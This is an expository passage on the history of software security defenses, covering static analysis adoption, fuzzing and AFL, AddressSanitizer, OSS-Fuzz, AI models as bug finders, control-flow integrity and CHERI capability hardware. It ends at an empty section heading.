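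Coverity responded by dropping checks whose results were hard to explain. For many years it did not report concurrency errors, which depend on the order in which simultaneous parts of a program run, because many users could not follow the explanations, even though the errors were not too difficult to find. The company used its most sophisticated analysis to suppress false warnings, since users did not have to understand warnings they never saw.

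Even customers who believed the warnings did not fix everything. Companies with more than about 1,000 warnings typically fixed only new ones, partly because changing old code can break it. Improving the tool could also upset customers. One company had fixed about 1,200 of 2,400 errors when it upgraded to a version that found 3,600. The manager was furious, because the upgrade seemed to undo the team's work and showed how much the older version had missed. Coverity then tried to keep changes in the results below 5% per release, which ruled out many improvements to the analysis.

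The 30% limit is one vendor's impression rather than an experimental result. Interviews with developers show that false warnings were only part of the problem. For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, all of whom thought such tools were worthwhile. Fourteen complained about how the tools presented their output, including long lists in which false positives hid the real errors. Nineteen said that many tools don't explain what the problem is, why it matters or what to do about it. The sample was small, and 16 of the 20 worked at one large company. All had used static analysis, so the interviews can't explain why other developers never tried it.

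### Warnings during code review

Google tried three times to get its developers to use FindBugs, a free analyzer for Java programs. Its engineers described the attempts in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018). The first began in 2006 and ran the tool nightly, listing the results on a web page that few people visited. In 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of the 3,954 they reviewed, but fixed only 16%. Many of the warnings described real errors that were not important enough to fix. The third attempt added the warnings to code review, in which a colleague checks each change before it enters the shared code. It ended in 2011, partly because false alarms had led developers to distrust the tool.

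Google's engineers then adopted a broader definition of a false alarm. An "effective false positive" is any warning after which the developer takes no useful action, even if the warning is correct. The company now applies one of two limits, depending on where a warning appears:

- A check that stops the compiler must produce no effective false positives. Before turning one on, Google's engineers fix every existing case in the company's code.
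- A check that comments during code review may produce up to 10%. Reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful", and Google disables a check that gets too many complaints until its author improves it.

In early 2018, code reviewers at Google clicked "Please fix" on static analysis warnings more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times a day. Google stopped some complaints by rewording the warning. For example, one check flagged the use of other placeholders in a text-formatting function that accepts only `%s`. About once a week, a developer reported this warning as wrong, until Google rewrote the message to state the rule directly.

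Facebook's experience shows the effect of timing separately from that of accuracy. Facebook first ran its analyzer, Infer, every night on its whole Android app. Engineers assigned 20 to 30 of the issues to developers, who fixed almost none of them, although the engineers believed that less than 20% were false. The engineers then had Infer comment on each change during code review. According to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019), developers fixed more than 70% of these issues, with the same analysis and the same rate of false positives. Facebook gave a fix rate of around 80% in a separate announcement.

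The developers gave two reasons for the change. A nightly report interrupted them while they were working on something else, whereas during code review they were already thinking about the code. A comment on new code also reaches the person who wrote that code, while the author of an old flaw may have left the company.

Timing may not explain the whole difference. The nightly trial was small, and warnings about old code may matter less because testing and use have already exposed the worst errors. In a Google survey, developers said 74% of the issues they saw while compiling were real problems, compared with only 21% of those in code that had already passed review. Still, both companies increased the use of static analysis mostly by changing when and how developers saw the warnings.

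These companies judge a check by its fix rate, the share of warnings that lead to a code change. Engineers can measure this without deciding which warnings were correct. *Long-Term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, a paper from Amazon, points out that a low fix rate means either many false alarms or warnings that developers can't act on.

A company can also accept more false alarms if it sends them to people whose job is to check them. Facebook did this with Zoncolan, which analyzes Facebook's website code for security and privacy flaws. Security engineers received its reports and could follow up on the important ones with the developers responsible. Zoncolan detected 43.3% of the company's severe security bugs, more than either manual reviews or reports from outsiders. Most companies don't have enough security staff to do this.

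### Barton Miller's class project

Fuzzing began in the fall of 1988, when Barton Miller, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was connected to his office computer over a telephone line during a thunderstorm. Noise on the line added stray characters to his commands, and some of the programs that received them crashed. He offered the problem as a project to the students in his operating systems course. Three teams tried it and one succeeded.

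In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1990) used a program called `fuzz` to feed up to 100,000 random characters to another program. Some tests used only printable characters, and others included control characters and the zero byte. The tested program failed if it crashed or ran forever, and passed if it stopped normally, whether or not its output made sense.

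The students tested 88 utilities, including compilers, editors and mail programs, on several versions of Unix. Not every system had every utility.

| System | Utilities tested | Crashed or hung | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAX | 85 | 25 | 29.4% |
| Sun | 83 | 21 | 25.3% |
| HP | 75 | 25 | 33.3% |
| Xenix | 55 | 16 | 29.1% |
| AIX | 49 | 12 | 24.5% |
| Sequent | 73 | 19 | 26.0% |

They also traced each failure to its cause. Array and pointer errors were the most common causes, and one failure resulted from the same programming practice that the Morris worm had exploited that November.

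Researchers did not take the work seriously at first. In *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a textbook chapter, Miller recalls that the first journal's reviews were "brutal" and one reviewer suggested he leave computer science. The paper had few equations and little formal argument, unlike most work on testing at the time. Another journal's editor found more sympathetic reviewers and published it. In 2022, the paper won an award for work on dependable computing, according to UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*.

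Vendors were slow to respond too. In *Fuzz Revisited*, Miller, Koski and colleagues (1995) found that the systems they had tested before were more reliable but still failed often. Some of the same bugs from 1990 remained, although Miller's group had published its tools, test data and suggested fixes. *Classic Fuzz Testing* (2025) collects the results of this and later studies.

| System | Earlier failure rate | Later failure rate |
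|---|---|---|
| HP-UX | 33% in 1990 | 18% in 1995 |
| AIX | 24% in 1990 | 20% in 1995 |
| Linux | 9% in 1995 | 12% in 2020 |
| macOS | 7% in 2006 | 16% in 2020 |

By 2020 fuzzing was a standard method, yet Miller's original test, which feeds programs random characters, still made 12 to 19% of the utilities fail on each of three current operating systems. Miller could not explain why Linux and macOS had higher failure rates than in earlier studies. The set of utilities changed between studies, so small differences in the rates mean little. But the high rates suggest that many ordinary programs had not benefited from fuzzing, even though the tools were free.

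### How AFL searches a program

Purely random input rarely gets far into a program. An image viewer, for example, rejects a file that does not begin like an image, so random characters test little more than that rejection. Modern fuzzers improve on this by changing valid inputs and by tracking which parts of the program each input reaches. The best-known is AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), which Michał Zalewski released in 2013. It works in a loop:

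1. The developer supplies a few sample inputs, called seeds, and compiles the program with extra instructions that record which blocks of code run.
2. AFL picks a seed.
3. It changes the seed at random, for instance by replacing or deleting some bytes.
4. It runs the program on the changed input and collects the record of which blocks ran.
5. If the program crashes or hangs, AFL saves the input for the developer.
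6. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, AFL adds it to the seeds. Otherwise it discards the input.
7. AFL returns to step 2 and continues until someone stops it.

Step 6 makes a large difference. Suppose a program accepts only files that begin with the letters `DATA`, and checks those letters one at a time. Four random bytes have a 1 in 256⁴ chance of passing, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. At 1,000 runs per second, the average wait would be about 50 days.

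Now suppose AFL starts with the four-byte file `xxxx` and replaces one byte per run. It has a 1 in 4 chance of picking the first byte and a 1 in 256 chance of changing it to `D`, so it takes 1,024 runs on average to produce `Dxxx`. The program then runs new code to check the second letter, so AFL keeps `Dxxx` as a seed. If AFL always continues from its newest seed, it gets all four letters right after about 4,100 runs, or four seconds. Real files are longer and AFL divides its time among many seeds, so the search takes more runs. The method loses its advantage if the program compares all four letters at once, because a partly correct guess then reaches no new code. Developers avoid much of this difficulty by supplying valid files as seeds.

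More powerful fuzzers analyze the conditions in a program's code and calculate inputs that satisfy them. Microsoft used one, SAGE, on its own products, and it found about a third of the bugs that file fuzzing uncovered during the development of Windows 7. But such tools are hard to build, and *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* notes that no fuzzer in common use works this way. AFL, by contrast, needs only a recompiled program and some sample files.

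### AddressSanitizer and its 73% slowdown

A fuzzer that detects only crashes misses many memory errors. In the function `greet`, an input of 50 letters makes `strcpy` write its final zero byte into the padding after the buffer. This is an overflow, but the program continues normally, so the fuzzer doesn't report it.

AddressSanitizer, a compiler option that Google engineers presented in 2012, makes the program stop at such errors. It keeps a map in which each byte describes the state of eight bytes of the program's memory, and the compiler adds code that checks this map before each read or write. AddressSanitizer places forbidden zones around every object. It also marks freed memory as forbidden and delays its reuse. In the example, the zero byte would land in a forbidden zone, so the program would stop and print the location of the faulty instruction.

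Fuzzing complements AddressSanitizer well, because AddressSanitizer can detect an error only if some input triggers it. Even then, AddressSanitizer misses some errors. *MallocSan* (Belkhiri, Dagenais and Lamothe, 2026) explains that, with tools of this kind, a faulty access can jump over the forbidden zone and land in another valid object.

AddressSanitizer slows programs by 73% on average, more than Baggy Bounds or SoftBound, which companies never adopted. But developers can run AddressSanitizer on their test machines and release a version without the checks, so customers notice no slowdown. Running as many tests as before takes 1.73 times as much computing time, which is usually a small expense next to the harm from a missed flaw.

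In production, AddressSanitizer's overhead would affect every user, and a busy server would need about 73% more processing capacity, far more than industry usually tolerates. The tool also increases memory use considerably, and an attacker who can choose which address is accessed may be able to avoid the forbidden zones. Google's engineers sometimes run tools of this kind on production traffic, but to find more bugs rather than to protect users.

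Earlier tools of this kind were much slower. Belkhiri and colleagues found that Memcheck, an older checker that works on compiled programs without their source code, made seven benchmark programs take 18.55 times as long to run. A fuzzer that runs 1,000 inputs per second without a checker would run about 54 with Memcheck and about 580 with AddressSanitizer.

### ClusterFuzz and OSS-Fuzz

A single fuzzing run doesn't help for long, because developers keep adding new code. Google built ClusterFuzz to fuzz Chrome continuously on many machines. In 2016, two years after researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, Google started OSS-Fuzz, which offers the same service to open-source projects.

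To join, a project's maintainers write build instructions and a short function that passes the fuzzer's input to their code. Google's machines then regularly build the latest version with AddressSanitizer or a similar tool and fuzz it. ClusterFuzz groups crashes that seem to have the same cause and shortens each input to the part that triggers the failure. It sends the maintainers a private report with the shortened input. After they change the code, it reruns the input to check the fix.

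Google provides OSS-Fuzz for free and pays for the machines. Project maintainers spend the time to set it up and fix the bugs it finds. De Wachter and colleagues put the number of projects at about a thousand in late 2026. For these projects, fuzzing is effectively on by default. Some large companies also made fuzzing routine for their own products. Microsoft, for example, requires it wherever a product accepts untrusted input.

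A thousand projects are a small part of all open-source software. De Wachter and colleagues chose widely used C and C++ projects that were not known to have been fuzzed much, and confirmed 187 memory errors in them. Their results suggest that many flaws remain where nobody has set up continuous fuzzing.

### AI models as bug finders

AI models can read code that no fuzzer has reached, but at first they produced many false alarms, as static analysis had. De Wachter and colleagues cite an early case where a leading model found a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel but made about 50 false reports for each correct one. In another case, small models on a single consumer graphics card found the right bug but reported so many false positives that it was hard to pick out. The results improved after someone added a step that checked whether an attacker's input could reach the suspicious code.

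Flaws are rare, which is part of the difficulty. In one evaluation by De Wachter and colleagues, a model estimated an average probability of 35% that a function was flawed, but only 0.5% of functions were. At that rate, 10,000 functions contain 50 flawed ones. Suppose a model finds 40 of these and wrongly flags 5% of the sound functions. It then raises about 498 false alarms, so 93% of its warnings are wrong. To keep the share of wrong warnings within Google's 10% limit for code review, it could wrongly flag at most 4 of the 9,950 sound functions.

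De Wachter and colleagues therefore used a small model only to decide what to examine first. Their system works in four stages:

1. It picks widely used projects, with a preference for those that have had little fuzzing.
2. Ordinary programs search each project for suspicious code, for example a copy that lacks a length check which developers added to a similar copy elsewhere.
3. The small model scores the candidates and puts them in order.
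4. More capable AI agents and human reviewers examine the candidates at the top. A candidate counts as a finding only if they can reproduce the error.

On its own, the model was poor at telling flawed functions from sound ones. Given one of each, it scored the flawed one higher 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to 56% when the sound function was the repaired version of the flawed one. In a test on 75 known vulnerabilities, the model's ranking put the flawed function among the project's first 25 candidates in 21% of cases, 1.4 times as often as a random order. Most of the protection against false alarms therefore came from the last stage.

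Larger models can do this checking themselves. An AI agent that suspects a flaw can write an input, run the program with AddressSanitizer and see whether the program fails. If it does, the maintainer gets the same kind of evidence a fuzzer provides. De Wachter and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that a single run of a model specialized in security validated 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and wrote patches for them. Each flaw could have let an ordinary user gain greater privileges. The run cost about $1.2 million, or $1,280 per flaw.

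AI has therefore made false alarms avoidable for anyone who pays for validation, but also made unchecked reports easy to produce. If a model produces 50 false reports for each correct one and someone sends them all to a project, volunteers have to check them. Maintainers can reduce this burden by accepting only reports that include a working test, as fuzzers' reports do, though this would exclude some real flaws that are hard to reproduce.

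Correct reports also take time. At one hour per patch, a maintainer working 40 hours a week would need about 24 weeks to review 948 patches. De Wachter and colleagues cite other researchers who argue that validation, rather than discovery, is now the bottleneck. The effort can be worthwhile, since the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, has credited AI analyzers with a large batch of real fixes. Coverity's customers could leave their old warnings alone partly because few people were likely to find the same flaws. This is riskier when an attacker can search the same code with a similar model.

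## Control-flow integrity, 2005 to 2026

Control-flow integrity (CFI) limits what attackers can do with the flaws that fuzzing and static analysis miss. It acts at the fifth step of an attack, just before the processor jumps to an altered address. *Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) named the method and presented a working version for Windows and a mathematical proof for a simplified machine. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Microsoft's research laboratory, but Microsoft shipped no form of CFI until November 2014, and that form was much less precise than the theory allowed.

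### Labels at destinations and checks before jumps

Most calls in a program go to a fixed function, and an attacker can't redirect them without changing the code itself. The danger lies in indirect transfers, where the program reads the destination from memory. These include calls through a function pointer, calls through a C++ object's table of functions, and returns. Abadi and colleagues protected them in three steps:

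1. Before the program runs, a tool works out its control-flow graph, a map of which pieces of code may pass control to which others.
2. The tool puts a label, which is simply a number, at every legitimate destination of an indirect transfer. Destinations that the same instructions may jump to share a label.
3. Before each indirect transfer, the tool inserts a check that the destination has the expected label.

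For a call through a pointer, the check looks roughly like this:

```
cmp  [eax+4], 17     # does the destination have label 17?
jne  fail            # if not, end the program
call eax             # if so, call it
```

The label is part of an instruction that does nothing, so it doesn't disturb the function that contains it.

The design assumes that the attacker can change any data in memory at any time. The checks still hold because they and the labels are in the program's code, which the attacker can't modify. CFI needs DEP, since otherwise an attacker could inject code that begins with the right label. It doesn't depend on a secret, so an information leak doesn't defeat it, though a leak can defeat canaries and ASLR.

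Abadi and colleagues tried CFI on 18 test programs with buffer overflows, and it stopped every attack. They also studied well-known exploits by hand and concluded CFI would have prevented most of them, including the Blaster and Slammer worms. It would not have stopped the Nimda worm, which made programs launch a command shell without leaving their permitted paths.

### Three functions with one label

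Suppose a program gives its `sort` function a pointer, `cmp`, to one of two comparison functions. The program's menu uses another pointer to call a function that runs system commands.

```c
int lt(const void *a, const void *b);    /* for ascending order */
int gt(const void *a, const void *b);    /* for descending order */
int run_command(const char *text);       /* for the menu */
```

According to the control-flow graph, `sort` may call `lt` and `gt`, and only the menu may call `run_command`. Fine-grained CFI therefore gives `lt` and `gt` the label 17 and `run_command` a different label, say 42. If an attacker overwrites `cmp` with the address of `run_command`, the check in `sort` finds 42 instead of 17 and ends the program.

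A coarse-grained version gives the same label to every function that the program might call through a pointer. All three functions then have label 17, so the check passes. `sort` calls its comparison function with pointers to two items in the list, and `run_command` treats the first item as a command. An attacker who supplied the list has therefore chosen the command.

| What the attacker writes into `cmp` | Coarse labels | Fine labels |
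|---|---|---|
| An address in the middle of a function | Blocked | Blocked |
| `run_command` | Allowed | Blocked |
| `gt`, when the program wanted `lt` | Allowed | Allowed |

Even fine labels can't prevent the last substitution, because `sort` legitimately calls both functions, but the only harm here is a list in the wrong order. Coarse labels are still useful because they block jumps into the middle of a function, as in the first row, where many gadgets begin. The 2005 prototype used coarse labels for calls.

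Returns are harder to protect with labels. If a program calls `strcpy` from 200 places, the graph allows `strcpy` to return to any of them, although only one is correct at any moment. Abadi and colleagues therefore added a shadow stack, which records the correct return address for each call.

| Version | Average overhead | Highest overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 16% | 45% |
| Labels for calls, shadow stack for returns | 21% | 56% |

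Both averages exceed the 10% slowdown at which industry usually rejects a defense. The test programs kept the processor busy throughout, and Abadi and colleagues expected a smaller slowdown on servers.

### Why exact labels clash with shared libraries

Now suppose `sort` belongs to a library that many programs share. One program passes it `lt` and `gt`, and another passes its own function, `by_date`. To assign exact labels, a tool must examine the library together with every program that uses it, but the library's maker doesn't know what those programs are. A program may also load a plug-in while it runs. If the plug-in adds another comparison function, the labels already in memory have to change.

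Szekeres and colleagues called this the main reason exact CFI had worked for operating system kernels, whose developers combine all the parts in one step, but not for ordinary programs. Coarse labels avoid the problem because each library can follow the same rule without information about the others.

A compromise is to derive the label from a function's type, meaning the kinds of values it takes and returns. A compiler can read the type from the function's declaration. In the example, `lt` and `gt` have the same type and `run_command` has a different one, so this method blocks the attack. It would still let `sort` call a function that deletes files if that function had the same type as `lt`.

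Type-based labels also cause false positives. Old C code often calls a function through a pointer of a slightly different type, for example one declared for `void *` when the function expects `char *`. This has always worked on most machines, but the check treats it as an attack, and LLVM's version ends the program immediately by default. Xu, Ghaffarinia and colleagues (2019), in *ConFIRM*, tested many CFI systems on the code features that large programs rely on. They estimated that 47% of the important features had incomplete support or weaker protection.

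### From prototypes to products

*Twenty years later* (Houy and Bartel, 2025) reports that nobody had a widely usable version of CFI for almost a decade, and that most attempts were too slow. Tice, Roeder and colleagues then built CFI into two production compilers, GCC and LLVM's Clang, as they describe in *Enforcing Forward-Edge Control-Flow Integrity in GCC & LLVM* (2014). Most of them worked at Google, and the group included Úlfar Erlingsson, who co-wrote the 2005 paper. Roeder (2014), in *[RFC] Simple control-flow integrity*, reported that an early version slowed Chromium by about 4% in one browser test.

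The table shows which forms of CFI reached users. The details come mainly from *SoK: On the Effectiveness of Control-Flow Integrity in Practice* (Becker, Hollick and Classen, 2024), a study of the forms real systems use.

| Defense | First shipped | Precision | Cost | On by default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Control Flow Guard | November 2014 | Coarse | A table lookup for each indirect call | Yes for almost all of Windows itself; other developers must compile for it |
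| LLVM's CFI in Chrome | 2016 | Fine, by type | Under 1% of running time | Yes on Linux with 64-bit Intel-type processors |
| LLVM's CFI in Android | 2017 | Fine, by type | As in Chrome, plus lookups between libraries | Only for selected components |
| LLVM's CFI in the Linux kernel | 2021 | Fine, by type | Reduced in 2023 with help from hardware | On in some phones; off in four major Linux distributions in 2023 |
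| Intel indirect branch tracking | 2020 | Coarse, one label | Very low | Not for ordinary Linux programs in 2023 |
| Intel shadow stack | 2020 | Exact, for returns | Very low | In Windows, for programs marked as compatible; not in the four Linux distributions in 2023 |

Control Flow Guard covers Windows most completely. When a program starts, Windows builds a map of the functions the program may call indirectly, and the program checks each indirect call against this map. Becker and colleagues found only 2.63% of the program files in a preview version of Windows 11 lacked this protection. But Microsoft removed Control Flow Guard from its bug bounty program in 2018, according to isopenbsdsecu.re's *Control-flow integrity*. Microsoft also developed a type-based successor, eXtended Flow Guard, but it was still available only in preview versions of Windows when Becker and colleagues studied it.

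Google needed at least six attempts to turn on CFI in Chrome for Linux. Chromium's *Enable Control Flow Integrity for the official Linux Chrome*, the description of the fifth attempt, lists earlier problems that included a bug in the build tools and a build machine that ran out of memory. In the description of the sixth, the Google engineer krasin (2015) reported a running-time overhead below 1% and a 7 to 9% increase in code size. Linking, the last stage of building the browser, took three to four times as long. As with AddressSanitizer, most of the burden therefore fell on the developer's machines rather than on users. Chromium's *Control Flow Integrity* dates the protection of C++ function tables to Chrome 54 and of ordinary function pointers to Chrome 68.

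### One unprotected library

In Android, LLVM's CFI had to work with old libraries compiled without it. When a protected program calls a function in another protected library, it can use a check in that library to confirm that the function has the right type. Unprotected libraries lack this check, so LLVM allows every call into them. An attacker who changes `cmp` can then send the program to any instruction in such a library, including one in the middle of a function.

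Becker and colleagues examined 33 Android system images. On Google's Pixel 7, about 7% of programs and 17% of libraries had CFI. Coverage was much higher on the Xiaomi 13, at 48% and 65%. But on every image, each protected program depended on at least one unprotected system library, such as the standard C library. Coverage was also growing slowly. In Google's generic version of Android, the share of protected programs rose from 4.9% in Android 10 to 9.3% in Android 14, while the share of protected libraries fell slightly.

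Becker and colleagues concluded that partial use of CFI has almost no security benefit. That is true against an attacker who can read and write memory freely and so can find an unprotected library. Partial use may still prevent a less capable attacker from using some of the targets that CFI rules out.

Houy and Bartel used a different detection method and found CFI in about 29% of Android 13's program files, but in under 1% of those in Ubuntu and Debian. The blog post *Paper Notes* (2025) objects that their tool recognizes only Clang's form of CFI on Arm processors. The Linux figure is therefore weak evidence about the use of Intel's hardware version. Ubuntu, Debian, Fedora and Arch Linux compiled their programs for that version by default in September 2023, although none yet had a kernel that could use the shadow stack.

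The kernel should be an easier case, since its developers can compile most of it together. Linux has supported Clang's CFI since version 5.13, but the same four distributions left it off in 2023, probably because it required Clang and distributions commonly use GCC. The Pixel 7, Xiaomi 13 and Galaxy S22 phones had kernel CFI, but the two models from Oppo and Vivo did not. Given Chrome's figures, compatibility and the choice of compiler explain these gaps better than running time does.

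### Intel's hardware version

Abadi and colleagues had sketched a processor instruction that would serve as a label, but did not expect such hardware soon. Intel's indirect branch tracking, which arrived about 15 years later, works much like their sketch. After an indirect call or jump, the next instruction must be a special marker, or the processor raises an error. All functions use the same marker, so `sort` could still call `run_command`. FineIBT, which Linux added in version 6.2, combines the hardware marker with a type check at the start of each function.

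Intel's shadow stack is more precise. Each call instruction stores the return address on both the ordinary stack and the shadow stack, and each return compares the two copies. Ordinary instructions can't write to the shadow stack. Most programs don't need recompiling, but programs that handle the stack in unusual ways need changes.

Software shadow stacks had failed on Intel-type processors because these processors can't store both copies of the return address in one step. After the call stores the first copy, another part of the program can change it before the second is made, and the shadow stack then records the attacker's value. Microsoft tested a software shadow stack called Return Flow Guard, found this weakness and others, and turned to Intel's hardware instead. LLVM removed its own version for these processors in release 9.0 because of the same weakness. Fixing it would have required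 changing how calls and returns work, which would have slowed programs unacceptably.

### Attacks that follow the permitted paths

In 2014 and 2015, several research groups showed that attackers could defeat coarse CFI. Becker and colleagues describe the main methods. In one, the attacker builds an attack from pieces of code that begin at the start of a function or just after a call, since coarse labels permit jumps to both. In another, the attacker creates fake C++ objects that make the program call genuine functions in an order the attacker chose. Type-based CFI stops the second method, but attackers can still look for a sensitive function whose type matches that of a call they control.

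Defenders of CFI reply that it makes attacks harder. Becker and colleagues argue that attackers may need a new technique for each program, and that some flaws become impossible to exploit. Sabine Houy, quoted by Umeå University, says wider use of CFI could "significantly raise the bar for attackers". This is plausible but hard to measure. The usual metrics count how many targets remain, and in the Windows preview a typical group of interchangeable functions had only one or two members. But a single target can be enough for an attacker if it is as useful as `run_command`.

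In *A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM's Control Flow Integrity* (2025), Houy, Kreyssig and colleagues tested LLVM's CFI on four real vulnerabilities with public exploits. They compiled each program with each of LLVM's seven types of check.

| Program | Flaw | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| sudo, which runs commands as an administrator | Heap overflow | Blocked | The exploit changed a function pointer |
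| eSpeak NG, a speech synthesizer | Stack overflow | Blocked | The overflow changed a function pointer |
| Bento4, a video toolkit | Use-after-free | Not blocked | The exploit crashed the program without redirecting it |
| libxmljs, a library for reading XML files | The program mistakes one type of object for another | Not blocked | The mistake involved no type conversion that CFI could check |

A 50% success rate would be a misleading summary of the result, because both exploits that CFI failed to block only made the program crash. CFI isn't designed to prevent crashes, and it ends the program itself when a check fails. On the other hand, a different exploit might get past CFI in sudo or eSpeak NG. The selection also left out the Linux kernel and flaws that depend on code a browser generates while running.

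One of the seven checks did stop Bento4, but the code that triggered it was harmless and written for an older C++ standard. *CFIghter* (Houy, Kreyssig and Bartel, 2025) tries to automate the repair of such false positives. It runs a project's own tests with strict CFI, finds the checks that fail wrongly, and relaxes enforcement as little as possible. It can find only the false positives that the tests trigger.

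### Erlingsson's proposal to combine defenses

Erlingsson (2025), in *How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software without Memory Safety*, argued that CFI should be one of four defenses that compilers apply together:

- Stack integrity moves any variable that the program accesses through a pointer off the main stack, so an overflow can't reach return addresses.
- CFI restricts each indirect call to functions of a compatible type.
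- Heap partitioning keeps different kinds of objects in separate regions, so an attacker can't easily place chosen data where a freed object was.
- Pointer integrity makes pointers hard to guess or forge, for example with Arm's pointer authentication.

The defenses cover each other's gaps. CFI with type-based labels doesn't protect returns, but stack integrity does. Erlingsson aimed to prevent most attacks that let an outsider run any code on a machine, without waiting a decade or more for companies to rewrite their software in safer languages. He did not claim that the combination provides memory safety.

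His main evidence is Apple, which has used these defenses since 2019. Successful attacks of this kind on its software have become rarer, and their market price has risen sharply. This supports the claim that such defenses make attacks more expensive, but it can't show how much CFI contributed. Apple also controls its processors, compiler and operating system, unlike most software makers.

Erlingsson wrote that the defenses need no significant effort for each application. The false positives that Xu, Houy and their colleagues found are evidence against this, at least for strict CFI in old code. Erlingsson acknowledged that using these defenses is "the exception, not the rule" because combining them takes uncommon expertise and investment. He therefore wanted researchers and standards bodies to define sets of protections that a developer could turn on with a single compiler option.

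## CHERI and the return of capability hardware, 2010 to 2026

Unlike CFI, CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) acts at the first steps of an attack, because the processor checks every memory access. The University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International began the project in 2010. Like the CAP computer and the Intel 432, a CHERI processor uses capabilities. Many earlier capability systems relied on new languages or entirely new software, whereas CHERI's designers extended ordinary processors and changed the compiler so that every C pointer becomes a capability.

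CHERI also does without tables. On the Intel 432, one memory access could require several table lookups, whereas a CHERI capability contains its own bounds and permissions. Watson, Chisnall and colleagues explain in *CHERI* (2024) that the processor can therefore check them while it calculates the address. They have a stake in CHERI's success, since they work at Cambridge, SRI, Microsoft, Google and SCI Semiconductor, a company that develops CHERI chips.

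### The fields of a CHERI pointer

A capability is twice the size of an ordinary pointer, so it is 128 bits on a 64-bit processor and 64 bits on a 32-bit one. The table shows the smaller format, from a poster on CHERIoT (2023), Microsoft's design for embedded devices.

| Field | Bits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Address | 32 | Where the pointer currently points |
| Base | 9 | Part of the first valid address |
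| Top | 9 | Part of the first address past the end |
| Exponent | 4 | The size of the units in which base and top count |
| Permissions | 6 | Whether the program may read, write or execute, among other rights |
| Object type | 3 | Whether the capability is sealed, which prevents the program from using or changing it for now |
| Reserved | 1 | Space for later additions |
| Tag | 1, stored separately | Whether the capability is genuine |

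Two complete bounds would make the pointer too large, so CHERI compresses them. Suppose `buffer` again occupies addresses 4096 to 4145, so the first address past the end is 4146. Nine binary digits per bound can hold only the remainder after division by 512, which is 0 for the base and 50 for the top. The processor works out the rest of each bound from the pointer's current address. If the pointer is at 4100, the nearest multiple of 512 below it is 4096, so the bounds are 4096 + 0 and 4096 + 50. The processor corrects for objects that cross a multiple of 512.

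Larger objects need larger units. An object of 100,000 bytes requires 256-byte units, so its bounds must be multiples of 256 and the memory manager pads it to 100,096 bytes.

Ordinary instructions can't set the tag. If a program overwrites part of a capability with ordinary data, or tries to widen the capability's bounds, the processor clears the tag. The program can still read the bits as data but can't use them to access memory.

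### What happens when `greet` overflows

On a CHERI processor, the overflow in `greet` goes as follows:

1. The function takes its capability for the stack and derives a narrower one for `buffer`, with the bounds 4096 and 4146.
2. `strcpy` receives this capability and increases its address by one after each letter. The bounds stay the same.
3. Before each write, the processor checks that the tag is set, that the permissions include writing and that the address is within bounds.
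4. After 50 letters the address is 4146. CHERI lets the program keep this pointer, but when `strcpy` tries to write through it, the processor raises an error, which normally ends the program.

The return address is also a capability, so if an attacker found another way to overwrite it, the hardware would clear its tag and the return would fail. These protections don't depend on a secret that could leak.

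The check doesn't automatically stop an overflow inside a structure, such as from a name field into an `isAdmin` field. The compiler can give each field its own bounds, but this breaks the common C technique of calculating a structure's address from a pointer to one of its fields.

### Freed memory

Because CHERI has no central table, `free` can't cancel all pointers to an object by changing one entry. Microsoft's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022) explains that the hardware provides only the building blocks for temporal safety, and software has to do the rest. The usual method has three steps:

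1. When the program frees a block, the memory manager puts it in quarantine and doesn't reuse it.
2. Once enough blocks have collected, the system searches memory for capabilities that point to them and clears their tags. It can do this reliably because the tags show which values in memory are pointers.
3. The memory manager releases the blocks for reuse.

An old pointer can therefore never reach a new object on the heap. But the searches take time and the quarantine takes up memory. The method also doesn't cover objects on the stack, because programs create and discard them too often. CHERIoT can search more frequently because embedded devices have little memory to search.

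Protection against use-after-free remains the weakest part of CHERI. In the talk *Memory Safety at Scale* (2026), Rebert, a member of Google's memory safety team, said that prototypes of such hardware protection carry a "heavy tax" and that wide use may require a breakthrough in processor design. *PoisonCap* (2026) proposes an addition to CHERI to block use-after-free without further overhead. In tests it was no slower than the existing search method combined with clearing freed memory.

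### Compartments

Code on a CHERI processor can reach only the memory for which it holds capabilities. A developer can use this to split one process into compartments. A compression library, for example, could receive capabilities only for its input and output. An attacker who took over the library could not reach the program's encryption keys. Code calls another compartment through a sealed capability, which can be used only to enter the function its creator chose.

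OpenSSH needed separate processes for this kind of protection, and messages between processes are slow. Grisenthwaite (2022), presenting for the chip designer Arm, claimed that compartments are orders of magnitude faster than separation by conventional memory hardware. The evidence came from early prototypes, which cut communication overhead by up to 90%. Compartments are less mature than CHERI's memory safety, and someone still has to decide where to divide the program.

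### From DARPA to the Morello board

DARPA, the US military's research agency, was CHERI's first funder. Watson, Moore and colleagues write in *Arm releases experimental CHERI-enabled Morello board* that DARPA supported the project from 2010 and contributed more than $30 million in two later programs. Arm joined in 2014. But for years CHERI existed only in simulators and on FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure to imitate a processor. According to Microsoft, the most advanced of these versions ran at 50 MHz and resembled a processor of the mid-1990s.

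In 2019 the UK announced Digital Security by Design, a £187 million program funded by government and industry. The program paid Arm to add CHERI to the Neoverse N1, a processor design that large cloud companies use in their servers. Arm released the resulting experimental board, Morello, in January 2022, with four processor cores running at 2.5 GHz. Morello was the first CHERI machine fast enough for developers to run complete operating systems and desktop programs.

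### How much code had to change

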